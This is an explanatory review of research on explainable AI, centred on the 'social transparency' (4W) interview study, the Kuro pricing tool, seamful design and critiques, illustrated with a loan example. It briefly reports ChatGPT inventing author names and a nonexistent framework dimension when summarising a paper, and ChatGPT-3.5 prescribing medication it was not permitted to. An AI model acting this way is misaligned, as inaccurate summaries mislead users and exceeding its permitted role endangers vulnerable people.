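*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without a background in AI. Both groups watched three simulated robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots took the same actions and differed only in their explanations. One gave a reason for each action in ordinary language, another described the action without a reason, and the third displayed numbers.

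The numbers were Q-values. In Q-learning, a program learns to estimate how useful each action *a* would be in each situation *s*, written *Q*(*s*, *a*). It then chooses the action with the largest value:

chosen action = arg max over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*)

A display of Q-values shows which action the robot rates highest, and by how much, but not why. For example, values of 0.9 for "left" and 0.4 for "right" don't reveal whether there is a boulder on the right.

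Every participant saw all three robots, which gave the experiment a two-by-three design. Participants judged them on five measures: confidence, intelligence, understandability, friendliness and whether they deserved a second chance. They also ranked the robots and explained their choices in writing.

Both groups trusted the numbers more than was justified. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), which discusses the same comparison, gives a different reason for each group. People with an AI background associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking, even when they could not fully understand them. People without one took the numbers' "cryptic incomprehensibility" as a sign of intelligence. Ehsan and colleagues found that the AI group was more likely to over-trust the numbers. Each group also used explanations in ways the designers had not intended.

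This is awkward for frameworks that give the most technical explanations to the most technical people. A developer may be able to interpret a table of SHAP values, but can also trust it because it looks rigorous. The robots' numbers were genuine, but *Explainability Pitfalls* adds that someone could exploit this trust by showing manipulated ones.

The robots always reached the food, so nobody had to choose whether to follow one that was failing, and the experiment therefore does not show that misplaced faith leads to bad decisions. Ehsan and colleagues also could not assign an AI background at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways that affected their judgements.

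Finer differences between people may matter less. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) tested 149 people on a system that flagged inappropriate comments and explained its decisions. Of the many characteristics studied, only age and the personality trait of openness were related to how well people actually understood the system. This gives reason to doubt elaborate personalisation, but it does not contradict Ehsan and colleagues, who compared two broad groups and asked mainly about their impressions. A lender could probably benefit more from separate explanations for loan officers and applicants than from one for each personality type.

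### Three meanings of "when"

The timing of an explanation can be defined relative to model building, a decision or the user's work. The terms ante hoc (understandable by design) and post hoc (explained after training) refer to model building. Ex ante explanations come before a decision, and ex post explanations come after it.

The two Latin distinctions are independent, though their terms look alike. The lender's formula is an ante hoc explanation whether the lender publishes it before anyone applies (ex ante) or sends it only to people it has refused (ex post). A surrogate model is a post hoc explanation, but if the lender fits one this year and puts it on its website, next year's applicants will receive it ex ante.

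In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, a paper on the EU's data protection law, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) distinguish explanations given before a decision (ex ante) from those given after it (ex post). They also separate explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a specific decision. They argue that an ex ante explanation can cover only how the system works in general, because there is no decision to explain yet, while an ex post explanation can cover both.

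The argument is less convincing for a simple, published formula. The refused applicant could have calculated a score of 1 before applying and seen that the two missed payments would lead to a refusal. The later explanation would add little, unless the lender had used different records or changed the formula. The distinction matters more when applicants cannot run the model themselves. A general description might mention income, missed payments and debt, but the applicant would learn how much each one counted only after the decision.

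Saying when an explanation is given also requires saying which decision it precedes. If a model returns a score and an officer then decides, an explanation shown to the officer comes after the score but before any refusal. This is the last point at which an explanation can change the outcome without an appeal.

### Explanations over a model's lifetime

Some people need explanations repeatedly. In Müller and colleagues' example, a model predicts whether an abalone, a type of shellfish, is old enough to harvest. Developers examine the model as a whole before anyone uses it. Farm workers later ask why it rejected a particular batch, and auditors periodically check that it treats different groups of abalone consistently.

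Producing a new explanation each time repeats work, and the explanations may contradict one another. Müller and colleagues therefore propose a permanent record that everyone can consult. It contains the observations of the model so far and a readable surrogate that must agree with all of them. When a new observation contradicts the surrogate, someone has to revise the surrogate and document the change.

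The outsider's rule from the loan example, "two or more missed payments means refusal", would fail this test as soon as the lender approved someone with two missed payments. Only a more detailed rule would then fit the record. A regulator can check rules against the record over time, but a rule that fits every past case may still fail to predict the next one. Müller and colleagues also assume that the model stays the same, which a lender that regularly retrains its model could not promise.

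### The moment in a user's work

The IBM practitioners said users particularly want explanations when they start using a system, when they decide whether to rely on it, when it returns an odd result, when it breaks down and when it changes. Questions about the training data and the meaning of outputs mostly come up at the start, while "why" questions tend to follow a surprise. One practitioner could not imagine busy doctors interrupting their work to read about an AI system, though they would probably want some confirmation of how it reached its decisions.

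Showing an explanation with every output does not always help. Mohseni and colleagues cite a study in which the effort of reading explanations sometimes outweighed the benefit, as with recommendations on Amazon and YouTube. In another study they cite, people wanted more information in critical situations.

Explanations may work least well when people want them most. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) describes an experiment in which people saw a system classify texts. Factual explanations, which give the reasons for an output, seemed suitable when the output matched what people expected, but neither factual nor counterfactual explanations seemed suitable when it didn't. A surprised user may first need to know whether the system has made a mistake, which a list of its reasons doesn't show.

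### Before or after forming a judgement

People can also receive an explanation before they have thought about a case themselves. Ehsan and colleagues note that designers often assume people read explanations carefully and analytically, despite growing evidence that people mostly rely on mental shortcuts. One shortcut is to treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. Interventions called cognitive forcing functions interrupt these shortcuts and encourage people to think analytically.

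Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three cognitive forcing designs in *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. A simulated AI offered advice that was sometimes wrong. In the ordinary designs, people saw the advice immediately. In the cognitive forcing designs, they had to ask for the advice, wait for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change that choice.

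People followed wrong advice less often with the cognitive forcing designs than with the ordinary explanations. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a lender that chose an interface based on its officers' preferences might choose the one that led to more mistakes. The benefit was greater for people with a high "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort.

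The main comparison grouped the three designs together, so it is stronger evidence for making people stop and think than for any particular order. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the order directly in *Who Goes First?*, with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found it less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Recording an answer first did not make them slower.

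Forming a judgement first may thus protect people from bad advice partly by making them resist all advice. Whether a loan officer should do so before seeing the model's advice probably depends on which error is more common. Officers who tend to approve whatever the model approves should record their own view first, but this could lead to worse decisions if they already override a reliable model too often.

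### What each person needs in the loan example

The table gives one reasonable arrangement for the loan. It assumes that an officer makes the final decision.

| Person | What they want to know | Useful explanation | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Is it worth applying? | The formula or a plain summary of what counts | Before applying |
| Applicant | Why did the lender refuse, and what can I do? | The main reason, the records behind it and changes that are actually possible | With the refusal, while there is still time to challenge it |
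| Loan officer | What can the model do, and where does it fail? | An overview of its data, its limits and typical errors | During training and after any change to the model |
| Loan officer | Should I accept this score? | The contributions for this applicant, beside the original file | Before the final decision, and after recording a first opinion if officers tend to follow the model too readily |
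| Developer | Does the model work as intended? | The weights, error rates for different groups and explanations of individual failures | Before release, then after complaints or retraining |
| Regulator | Does the lender treat similar applicants consistently? | Test results, a record of changes and explanations for a sample of decisions | At inspections and after complaints |

At a small lender, one employee might both maintain the model and decide on loans. That person would need the developer's row and the officer's row at different times in the same week.

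The officer may also want to know what coworkers did with similar scores, which none of the nine categories in the question bank covers. Liao and colleagues found that some users might be interested in other people's experience with a system, and suggested "social explanations" that would show what those people did and how it turned out.

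## What is social transparency, and what did its study find?

A loan officer who sees a score of 1 and a table of contributions can work out how the formula treated the applicant but may still not know whether to follow the score. Social transparency would also show the officer who did what with earlier outputs, when and why. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, who brought the idea to AI in *Expanding Explainability* (2021), call these four elements the 4W. They explored the idea in interviews with 29 people.

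### Where the idea came from

The idea grew out of research on how people work together through computers. Erickson and Kellogg, in *Social Translucence* (2000), begin with a door in their office building that could hit someone on the other side if opened quickly. A sign that read "Please Open Slowly" did little good. They argue that a glass window in the door would work better for three reasons. People could see each other (visibility). Someone who knew another person was there would follow the ordinary rule against hitting people with doors (awareness). Even someone who didn't care would open the door slowly, because the person on the other side would know they had been seen (accountability). Accountability here means feeling answerable to whoever is watching, which is looser than a duty to justify oneself to a body that can impose consequences.

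Most software has no such window. One of the two researchers had asked accountants at a large firm how they would use a proposed database of the firm's internal documents. To the researchers' surprise, the accountants wanted to use it to find out who had written the documents. A colleague who had worked with a client would know the politics and history that reports usually leave out, and could provide an introduction.

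Gutwin and Greenberg (2001), in *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware*, studied the narrower case of two to five people working at the same time in a shared computer workspace. People around a physical whiteboard can see each other's hands and bodies, but on an electronic one they may see only a moving pointer. The framework helps designers decide which of the missing information to restore. As Ehsan and colleagues summarise it, people need to know who is doing what, and where. For past events they also need to know how and when, but the list does not include why.

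Social networks let onlookers watch exchanges they have no part in. *Social transparency in networked information exchange* (2012), by Stuart, Dabbish and colleagues, described this and is the source of the name "social transparency". It distinguishes the visibility of people's identities, content and interactions. Onlookers can draw conclusions from each. For example, someone who watches how others interact can learn a community's norms. Stuart and colleagues described features already common online, whereas Ehsan and colleagues had to imagine an equivalent for an AI system.

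Ehsan and Riedl first raised that question in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, a year before the interview study. Their example is an engineer who must choose the size of the rented cloud computers (virtual machines) that run a company's online services. If the machines are too small, the services may crash, and if they are too large, the company wastes money. An AI system recommends a size and supports it with data on past usage. But the engineer answers to several other teams and may hesitate to accept the recommendation without knowing what they think. Ehsan and Riedl suggest that those teams could upvote the recommendation.

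Ehsan and Riedl borrowed their general approach, critical technical practice, from the AI researcher Philip Agre. A researcher identifies a field's main assumptions, looks for what they neglect, and then builds technology around it. Ehsan and Riedl argue that explainable AI mostly assumes explainability is a problem about models and neglects the people around the model.

### "Why should I follow this advice?"

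Ehsan and colleagues define an explanation broadly, as an answer to a why-question. They ask the reader to imagine a salesperson at a cloud software company who is preparing a bid for a large bank. A well-tested AI tool recommends a price and shows how it reached that price. The salesperson finds the reasoning sound and submits the bid, but the bank chooses a competitor.

The tool explained why the model recommended the price, but the salesperson also needed to know why they should follow the recommendation. That could depend on things the model had no data about, such as the client's internal budget, a new regulation or a pandemic. Other salespeople might have known about them.

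The argument doesn't depend on the lost bid, which proves little because even a well-informed salesperson loses some. A colleague's note could record that the applicant was in hospital. Even an attribution perfectly faithful to the lender's formula would omit this, because it is not one of the inputs.

It is less clear that the note explains the AI system, because it contains nothing about how the formula turns missed payments into points. Under a narrower definition of explanation, it is only useful background. Ehsan and colleagues reply that the system people need to understand includes both the AI and its users, since together they produce the decision. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) points out that designers can add the 4W without changing the model, even if it is a black box. A lender could therefore add the 4W and still keep its formula secret.

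### The workshops

Ehsan and colleagues ran four workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies who used AI systems or had some other stake in them. The workshops started from written scenarios in cybersecurity, hiring, healthcare and sales, in which someone considers whether to accept an AI's recommendation. Participants drew mock-ups of the screen and discussed what they would want to know about the system's other users.

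The participants came up with the name 4W. They wanted the "why" to be free text because fixed categories would lose the nuances of a decision. Ehsan and colleagues then chose the sales scenario for the interviews because people outside sales could also follow it.

Four pilot sessions led to a final design with only three colleagues' records, intended to give some variety without overwhelming people. The interviewer also revealed the screen one block at a time because the pilot participants had found the full screen cluttered.

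### The screen

The mock-up shows a sale of access-management software to an invented client, Scout Inc. The first block contains the details of the sale, the AI's recommended price of $100, and a feature-importance explanation, which lists the considerations behind the price, such as the product's cost and the seller's quota. A conventional explainable-AI system might show only this block.

The second block summarizes how many teammates had received the recommendation and how many had sold at the recommended price. The remaining three blocks each describe one colleague's earlier sale. In one, a director called Jess had sold below cost to keep a customer. One comment mentioned the effect of Covid-19, which was still disrupting business when the interviews took place in 2020.

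The table shows how the records represented each element and adds an invented equivalent for the refused loan applicant. The last column gives the average rank participants later assigned to each element, where 1 is the most important.

| Element | On the pricing screen | For a loan officer | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | Whether the colleague accepted the AI's price, and whether the sale succeeded | A colleague approved a loan despite a score of 1, and the borrower repaid it | 1.90 |
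| Why | A comment in the colleague's own words | "Both missed payments were during a hospital stay" | 1.97 |
| Who | Name, job title and photograph | A senior loan officer | 3.03 |
| When | The date of the decision | Eight months ago | 3.10 |

The "what" is also harder to record for loans than for sales. A salesperson usually finds out whether a client accepted a price, but a lender finds out whether an applicant would repay only if it approves the loan. A record of past loan decisions could therefore show that an officer was wrong to approve someone, but almost never that an officer was wrong to refuse someone.

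### The interviews

The 29 participants came from six companies. All had used, designed or developed an AI system with several users. Ehsan and colleagues had trouble recruiting busy salespeople. They report eight, but their list of participants includes nine, along with 11 people who worked in cybersecurity and five in healthcare.

Four of the five healthcare participants were designers, and the fifth was both a doctor and a data scientist. Their comments about what radiologists and cancer specialists want are therefore mostly informed but secondhand reports from people who build tools for them.

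The interviews took place by video call and lasted 58 minutes on average. Participants first described an AI system from their own work and what they or its users needed explained. They then played the part of the salesperson. After seeing only the first block, they named a price and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 10. The interviewer then revealed and talked through the summary and the three colleagues' records while participants thought aloud. Participants described their three main reactions to the new information, gave a final price and confidence rating, and ranked the 4W. Finally, they considered how the idea might work in their own field, ranked the 4W again for that setting, and discussed what could go wrong.

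Two of the researchers coded the recordings and transcripts independently, grouped their codes into themes, and compared the results until they agreed. Most of the paper's findings come from this analysis of what people said. The prices, ratings and ranks served mainly to guide it.

### Prices, confidence and ranks

| Measure | After the AI's price and explanation | After the colleagues' records | Direction of change |
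|---|---|---|---|
| Mean price | $110.7 (standard deviation 57.2) | $73.8 (standard deviation 15.8) | 26 of 29 lowered their price |
| Mean confidence, out of 10 | 6.4 (standard deviation 1.7) | 8.3 (standard deviation 0.9) | 24 of 29 became more confident |

The average price fell by a third, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers were spread, fell by more than two-thirds. Because the answers varied so much at the start, a few very high prices could have raised the first average and exaggerated the fall. They could not have skewed the count of 26 people out of 29 in the same way.

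Participants ranked "what" and "why" clearly ahead of "who" and "when", but "what" was only slightly ahead of "why", with an average rank of 1.90 compared with 1.97. If all 29 people ranked all four elements, the rank totals were 55 and 57, so the two would have tied if one participant who put "what" immediately above "why" had swapped them. The order stayed the same when participants thought about their own fields.

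Participants said they first looked at what had happened, then read the comment if the outcome seemed interesting. One suggested presenting the outcome as a very short summary, with the reasons available to anyone who wanted them. Knowing this is probably more useful to a designer than knowing the difference in rank.

### What the numbers cannot show

The study had no control group that didn't see the colleagues' records, so it is unclear how much the prices would have changed if participants had just thought about the sale for a few more minutes. The interviewer also guided participants through the new information and asked for their reactions before they gave a final price, which alone could have suggested that the price should change.

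The invented comments are a more serious problem, because they gave participants reasons to lower the price. In them, a director had sold below cost and a pandemic was under way. Lowering the price was a sensible response, but if the comments had described three colleagues selling easily at $120, the average might well have gone up. The fall therefore shows that participants took the comments into account, but not that social transparency in general makes people ask for less.

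There was also no correct price, because Scout Inc. was fictional and could not accept or reject an offer. Ehsan and colleagues think the records helped participants "set their price more cautiously". A low price is cautious if the main danger is losing the client. But if the client would have paid $100, a salesperson who asked for $73.80 would have lost about a quarter of the possible revenue.

The same gap makes the confidence ratings hard to interpret. More information tends to make a decision feel better supported, whether or not it improves the decision. Whether the rise from 6.4 to 8.3 is good or bad depends on whether the final prices were better or worse than the first ones.

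The participants also didn't use a real system. The three records they saw were short and relevant, and each included a reason and an outcome. Salespeople using a real tool would have to find the useful records among many others, some with vague comments or none.

Ehsan and colleagues say that the study was "not designed to quantitatively evaluate" the effect of social transparency. They say readers should treat its insights as "formative instead of evaluative", meaning that they help develop an idea but do not test whether it works. They also acknowledge that the findings depend on the scenario.

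Ehsan and Riedl had already outlined a better test in *Human-centered Explainable AI*. It would give one group only technical explanations and another both technical and social information, then compare how confident each group was about acting on the recommendation. This would add the control group the study lacked, but it would still measure confidence, not decision quality. A stronger version would use past cases with known outcomes, including some in which the colleagues had been wrong.

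Participants' accounts of their own jobs are more convincing than the prices, at least those they gave before seeing the mock-up. One senior salesperson already used an AI pricing tool that displayed a confidence level and what he called "gibberish that the engineers will understand". He could use it only because other salespeople gave him background on the client. A participant from a security operations centre, where analysts respond to alerts about possible attacks, said staff sometimes ignored even good recommendations. Doing nothing felt safest because they did not know what colleagues elsewhere were doing, and one change could have effects across the organisation.

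### Three levels of context

Ehsan and colleagues sort what participants learned from the records by subject into three levels: technological, decision-making and organisational. One comment can belong to all three, as Jess's did.

| Level | What people can see | Claimed effects |
|---|---|---|
| Technological | The AI's past outputs and how people responded to them | More appropriate trust in the AI |
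| Decision-making | The circumstances of similar past decisions and colleagues' informal knowledge | Better and more confident decisions, and more willingness to challenge the AI |
| Organisational | Norms, values and who knows what | Clearer expectations, easier audits and quicker access to the right colleague |

**Technological context.** Participants thought the records gave them a more realistic picture of the AI's performance. One participant, who designs explainable-AI systems, ended up trusting the AI less but feeling more confident in their own judgement. Others also distinguished trust in the AI from confidence in themselves. The rise to 8.3 was in people's confidence in their own prices, so it does not mean that they trusted the tool more.

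Three sales are too few to judge a pricing tool, however, and their outcomes are ambiguous. If a colleague rejected the AI's price and made the sale at a discount, the client might have paid the full price anyway. The summary of all past recommendations is better evidence, but its outcomes are ambiguous in the same way.

The second route to trust is through colleagues. Participants described "transitive trust", in which people come to trust a tool because a colleague they trust uses it. Ehsan and colleagues think this could especially help new users, because it takes little effort. But transitive trust is a weak guide to when the AI is right. A respected loan officer may accept a score because it is accurate or because there was no time to check it, and someone who sees only "accepted" can't tell which.

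**Decision-making context.** Many participants mentioned "crew knowledge", the informal knowledge that a team builds up through experience and rarely writes down, such as the habits of a particular client. (Most had said "tribal knowledge". Ehsan and colleagues replaced the term after discussing its connotations with Indigenous community members, and the participants agreed that "crew" meant the same.)

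The records showed people factors missing from the model, such as the pandemic, and let them compare the new case with earlier ones. One salesperson noticed that a colleague had given an earlier discount in different circumstances, and argued that this client was growing and should pay something closer to the profitable price. This is some evidence that people did not simply follow Jess, although nearly everyone lowered the price in the end.

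Records of colleagues' decisions can also make it easier to reject the AI's advice. Most participants' employers required them to use AI systems, and disagreeing with the system often meant extra reports and a manual review. Some said that a director's discount gave them permission to offer one too. A security analyst said that people feared being blamed for a mistake, and that knowing of even one other person who had done something similar "distributes the risk".

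That could help a loan officer who has good reason to override a refusal. But it could also reassure an officer whose reason is poor, if a colleague once did the same. The benefit depends on whether the earlier decision was right, which the record may not show.

**Organisational context.** Participants inferred from Jess's discount that selling below cost was acceptable and that the company valued its relationships with customers. Few companies write such things down, so new employees might otherwise take months to learn them. One participant said the comments showed what the company expected and "what I can also get away with", though the company may not want employees to learn the latter.

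Participants also wanted to contact the people in the records. One would have called Jeff, another of the invented colleagues, because his sale was the most recent. The accountants had wanted to use their firm's documents the same way two decades earlier. These responses suggest that a name and a date can be useful even when the comment is poor.

Ehsan and colleagues connect this to transactive memory, the way a group spreads knowledge among its members and keeps track of who knows what. They suggest that people who repeatedly see each other's decisions might eventually develop a "collective mind", a shared way of approaching problems. An interview of about an hour cannot test a process that would take months or years. The more modest claim that people want this information has better support, because some teams already collect it. One cybersecurity team kept a manual history of false alarms,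 and another participant's colleagues messaged each other to ask what they had done about the AI's alerts.

Finally, participants expected the records to help with audits and with investigations after a cyberattack, because they would show who made a decision and why. For anyone to be held accountable for the decision, somebody would also have to examine the record and be able to act on it.

### The risks participants named

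The analyst who praised the records for audits also saw "a dark side", because an employer that likes to watch its staff could use them for surveillance. The analyst's own company focused on the problem rather than the person, but other companies might not. Other participants worried that employers could force people to share their past performance, or asked who would see the information and how they could use it. Salespeople mostly welcomed full visibility, but many participants from healthcare and government services had reservations.

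Erickson and Kellogg had anticipated this problem. They chose the word "translucence" over "transparency" partly because of the tension between visibility and privacy. Their example is an election, where votes must stay secret but be counted in the open. A loan system might similarly show colleagues the reason for an override but not the officer's name, and show auditors both.

Several participants proposed something similar, with job titles in place of names or only combined figures for the whole team. This would protect staff, but they could no longer call a named colleague such as Jeff. It also would not protect the customers in the records. A comment about a hospital stay helps the next loan officer because it contains a fact about somebody's health. Participants did say that comments should leave out private details, such as proprietary information.

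Participants' most prominent worry about bias was groupthink, where people conform to the majority. They also thought that people might follow a senior colleague or a friend regardless of the merits, and that names and photographs could affect how much weight people gave a comment. A human-resources manager was reluctant to use social transparency in hiring, where the consequences of bias would be worse. Participants' prices were much closer together after everyone had read the same three records, which is consistent with groupthink but could also mean that people had learned something useful.

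A busy tool could also collect thousands of comments, and a doctor may have only moments to decide. Participants suggested summaries, statistics, or records shown only on request. Ehsan and colleagues add that users could filter the records or set their own definition of a similar case. As with any example-based explanation, the loan officer would still have to decide which past applicant is the closest match.

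Some participants, mainly data scientists, wanted to feed the comments back into the AI as training data, which might let the model learn about factors it had missed. But other participants wanted to know whether a reason came from the model or from a person, so they could decide how far to trust each. Ehsan and colleagues therefore suggest it may be best to keep the two kinds of explanation visibly separate.

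Records can also go out of date when the model changes. If the lender halved the penalty for missed payments, an old note that the formula penalized them too heavily would mislead anyone who didn't know about the change. Ehsan and colleagues recommend marking such changes on the older records.

All of this assumes that people write the comments. Explaining a decision takes extra work, and most of the benefit goes to whoever reads the explanation later. A designer of cancer-care software said it was already hard to get specialists to give feedback to a system, because they had so little time and were in effect working for free. The most experienced loan officers would probably write the most useful comments but also have the least time to write them.

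## How have later proposals extended or challenged social transparency?

The 2021 interviews used a mock-up, so they could not show whether busy staff would write comments for their colleagues. *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) describes one company where staff did, with users of a pricing tool recording more than 400 decisions in one week. Other researchers want systems to also show the AI's known weaknesses, or the role that users think it plays. Some critics object that explainable AI is beyond repair, and others that transparency among colleagues does little for the people their decisions affect.

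### Kuro

A large technology company spent $5 million on Kuro (a pseudonym), a tool that recommended prices for sales typically worth $500,000 to $2 million. The tool was 90% accurate and showed the top three features and a confidence figure beside each price. Yet only 10% of the sellers used it, and only 2% of those found it useful. The company recruited one of the researchers to work on the problem.

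Less experienced sellers saw Kuro as "godlike" and felt unable to disagree with it, so they avoided it. More experienced sellers thought they knew better than Kuro. Overriding a price led to audits and escalations, and new staff did not know which changes were acceptable. Kuro's designers had assumed that one person would work alone with the tool, but a team of five typically served each client. Many sellers walked over to a colleague and asked.

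The sellers wanted to see how others had responded to Kuro's prices. The researchers first tried a shared spreadsheet, where sellers entered each borderline recommendation's ID, whether they had accepted it, and a tweet-length reason. Sellers also started adding "+1" to comments they found useful. Engagement rose from 10% to 42%, even though sellers had to leave their usual software to use the spreadsheet. The company then built the 4W into Kuro, and engagement reached 87%.

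This is better evidence that people want such records than the interviews are, because the sellers spent working time on the records. But Ehsan and colleagues describe no comparison group for Kuro, which is a deployed system, so part of the rise may have come from a year of attention to the sellers' complaints. The figures also measure how much sellers used Kuro, not whether they set better prices. A trial that gave the records to only some sales teams could test whether the records increase use and improve prices.

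### Charting the gap

The "sociotechnical gap" in the paper's title is Ackerman's term, from 2000, for the difference between what people need socially and what technology can support. The gap is hard to close permanently because people's needs are nuanced and keep changing, while software is rigid. Ehsan and colleagues therefore try to map the gap so that a team can decide where to work on it.

The researchers developed their framework at Kuro's company in two workshops, each with 28 staff, including engineers, managers and data scientists. In the first, four teams proposed seven technical topics and 12 social ones, decided that 19 were too many to be practical, and merged them into three technical and three social topics. In the second, the researchers offered a new questionnaire for every topic. Participants objected to the extra work, so the group took questions from existing guidelines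 instead, including Liao and colleagues' question bank. Even then, one developer called a 36-item fact sheet on explainability "too much trouble for too little value".

The table lists the six topics, with an invented question for the lender beside each.

| Side | Topic | Question for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Data | Which past borrowers do the records cover? |
| Technical | Model | For which applicants is the formula least accurate? |
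| Technical | Explanations | Can the system answer "why not" as well as "why"? |
| Social | Trust | Do officers follow the score too readily, or ignore it? |
| Social | Actionability | What can an officer do after reading the contributions? |
| Social | Values | Does overriding a score count against an officer? |

A team can take the topics in any order and return to one when it learns something new. The result should be a partial solution with known drawbacks, which Ackerman called a first-order approximation. Ehsan and colleagues consider social transparency one of these. Training is another option, since it can correct people's expectations of a system without changing the system.

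The second case was a prototype that analysed the Facebook posts of consenting mental-health patients. In interviews and focus groups, clinicians worried that patients would censor their posts if they knew who was reading them, and that overworked staff would have no time for the results. They also wanted to know how colleagues had used the tool. For example, a therapist who saw that a psychiatrist had ignored a worsening trend would not know whether the psychiatrist had a good reason. The 4W remained a suggestion for a later version. Ehsan and colleagues then applied the framework to a third case, a cybersecurity tool for finding network ports people had forgotten to close.

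Because the framework came out of the Kuro project, Kuro's success is not an independent test of it. The workshop participants included no sellers, although the researchers consulted sellers separately. A team that maps the gap may even find that it should not add an explanation. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, which covers tools for clinical decisions, warns that a system with explanations might not bridge the gap any better than one without them.

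### Showing the seams

*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) proposes revealing some of the imperfections that software designers often hide to make a system feel seamless. It defines a seam as a mismatch between what designers assumed about an AI system and what happens when people use it. *Explainable AI Reloaded* compares revealing seams to mapping the Wi-Fi coverage in a house. The map does not improve the signal, but it helps people avoid the dead zones.

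The method has three steps, which the loan example can illustrate.

1. The team imagines a failure, such as the lender refusing people who would have repaid.
2. It asks how it could cause that failure on purpose. One way would be to count every missed payment equally, whatever the reason. The seam is that the designers expected missed payments to reflect a person's finances, but some of them reflect a stay in hospital.
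3. It decides which seams to show and which to hide. The lender could tell its officers that the formula does not know why anyone missed a payment.

This would fill a gap in the 4W, because a warning about the seam could help the first officer who handles a case involving a hospital stay, before any colleague has written a note about one. But the warnings cover only failures the team thought of, while colleagues may record ones nobody foresaw, so a lender would do well to have both.

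The third step is the most open to abuse. *Explainability Pitfalls* suggests hiding information that distracts people, but a lender might find a seam "distracting" because it would encourage appeals. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts mechanistic interpretability for non-experts, cites Inman and Ribes's observation that no system reveals everything. Designers therefore always have to choose what to reveal, which makes it more important to settle who makes that choice.

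*Explainable AI Reloaded* reports that, in a design study with 43 people, seams helped reveal an AI's blind spots, gave users an idea of where to start investigating, and helped teams anticipate harm. But the participants worked through imagined failures on a virtual whiteboard, so the study supports seams as a design exercise and leaves open whether users who see them make better decisions.

### Explaining a closed model from outside

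*Explainable AI Reloaded* begins with a 2023 test in which one of its two authors asked ChatGPT to summarize the paper on the sociotechnical gap, which both had helped to write. The summary was fluent, but it gave made-up names for the paper's authors and added a "cultural" dimension to a framework that has only a social and a technical one. He almost missed the second mistake. He had no access to the model's internals, and the paper questions whether seeing them would have helped, since a school pupil who wants to use ChatGPT for homework gains little from knowing what activates neuron 2142.

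The paper therefore recommends three ways to explain an AI system without opening the model: social transparency, seams, and working "around the edges", which uses only inputs and outputs. In the third approach, for example, software can break a difficult question into smaller, related ones that are easier to check. If an applicant asks a chatbot whether an old missed payment will affect a new application, the software could also ask how long such records last and who keeps them. Wrong answers to these would be a reason to distrust the main answer. The paper cites evidence that such questions help people judge whether to trust a model, though a model can answer the easier questions correctly and still get the main one wrong.

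The paper judges explanations by their actionability, meaning what a person can do with them. This requirement is sensible but not sufficient, because people can also act on a false explanation. The paper also overstates the evidence for social transparency. It says the 2021 study found that the 4W helped people calibrate their trust in the AI, but the study was not designed to test that.

### A fifth W

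Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Addressing Social Misattributions of Large Language Models*, propose adding "which" to the 4W, referring to the role and personality that people attribute to a language model. The designers intend one role, but users may infer another from the way the model talks. The new question therefore covers both which attributions are justified in a given setting and which ones a given user is making.

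Their example is a person with depression who treats a chatbot as a "digital psychiatrist", although its designers meant it only to provide support. After a few good conversations, the person also comes to see it as caring, and may then follow its suggestions as if they came from a qualified professional. Ferrario and colleagues cite a report that ChatGPT-3.5 had prescribed medication to people with anxiety or depression, which it was not allowed to do.

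They argue that language models cannot be experts in psychiatry because they lack genuine understanding. The proposal doesn't depend on this claim, which some would dispute. A chatbot with excellent medical knowledge would still have no authority to prescribe. Similarly, a loan applicant might mistake a lender's chatbot for an impartial adviser when the lender built it to sell loans.

Unlike the 4W, "which" could help someone who uses an AI system alone, with no colleagues to learn from. Ferrario and colleagues sketch two ways to provide it, but leave the development of both to future work. An organisation could publish a list of suitable and unsuitable roles, with examples, or software could check a conversation for signs of a mistaken attribution and warn the user when the risk passed a threshold. Ferrario and colleagues suggest comparing these warnings with an ordinary disclaimer. The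 second method would monitor very private conversations, so it would raise the same fear of surveillance as the records of colleagues' decisions.

### The case against reform

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that human-centred changes cannot fix explainable AI because its foundation is faulty. They mainly criticise the use of a surrogate model (M₂) to explain a black box (M₁). If M₂ matches M₁ completely, then M₁ was already understandable and didn't need a surrogate. Otherwise, people need a third model, M₃, to explain how the two are related. The same problem then applies to M₃ and to every further model, without end.

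On this view, better interfaces and expert review make matters worse. An expert who approves an unfaithful explanation creates "expert-endorsed misinformation". Social transparency could spread such errors further. Suppose a faulty attribution shows missed payments as the reason for a loan applicant's score, when the score really reflects the applicant's postcode. Five loan officers accept the score and write down the wrong reason. A sixth officer sees that they all agreed and has less reason to check.

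The paradox is weaker than it looks. An outsider who recovers the lender's three secret weights has a surrogate that matches the formula exactly. The formula was a black box until then, so the surrogate served its purpose. Afroogh and colleagues' own definition of a black box includes systems that are only temporarily opaque. An imperfect surrogate doesn't require an endless series of further models either, because the outsider can compare the rule "two or more missed payments means refusal" with the lender's decisions and see where it fails. With a large neural network, nobody can check every case, so unfaithful explanations remain a practical worry.

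Social transparency also contains no surrogate, since a colleague's note describes what a person did. Afroogh and colleagues say that their paper is about post hoc explanations of models rather than human-centred approaches in general, yet they extend its conclusion to human-centred reform. They cite Kuro's 10% engagement to show that an accurate system can fail when its designers overlook social factors, but they leave out the later rise to 87%. That figure doesn't measure the quality of the prices, but it is directly relevant to whether human-centred changes can help.

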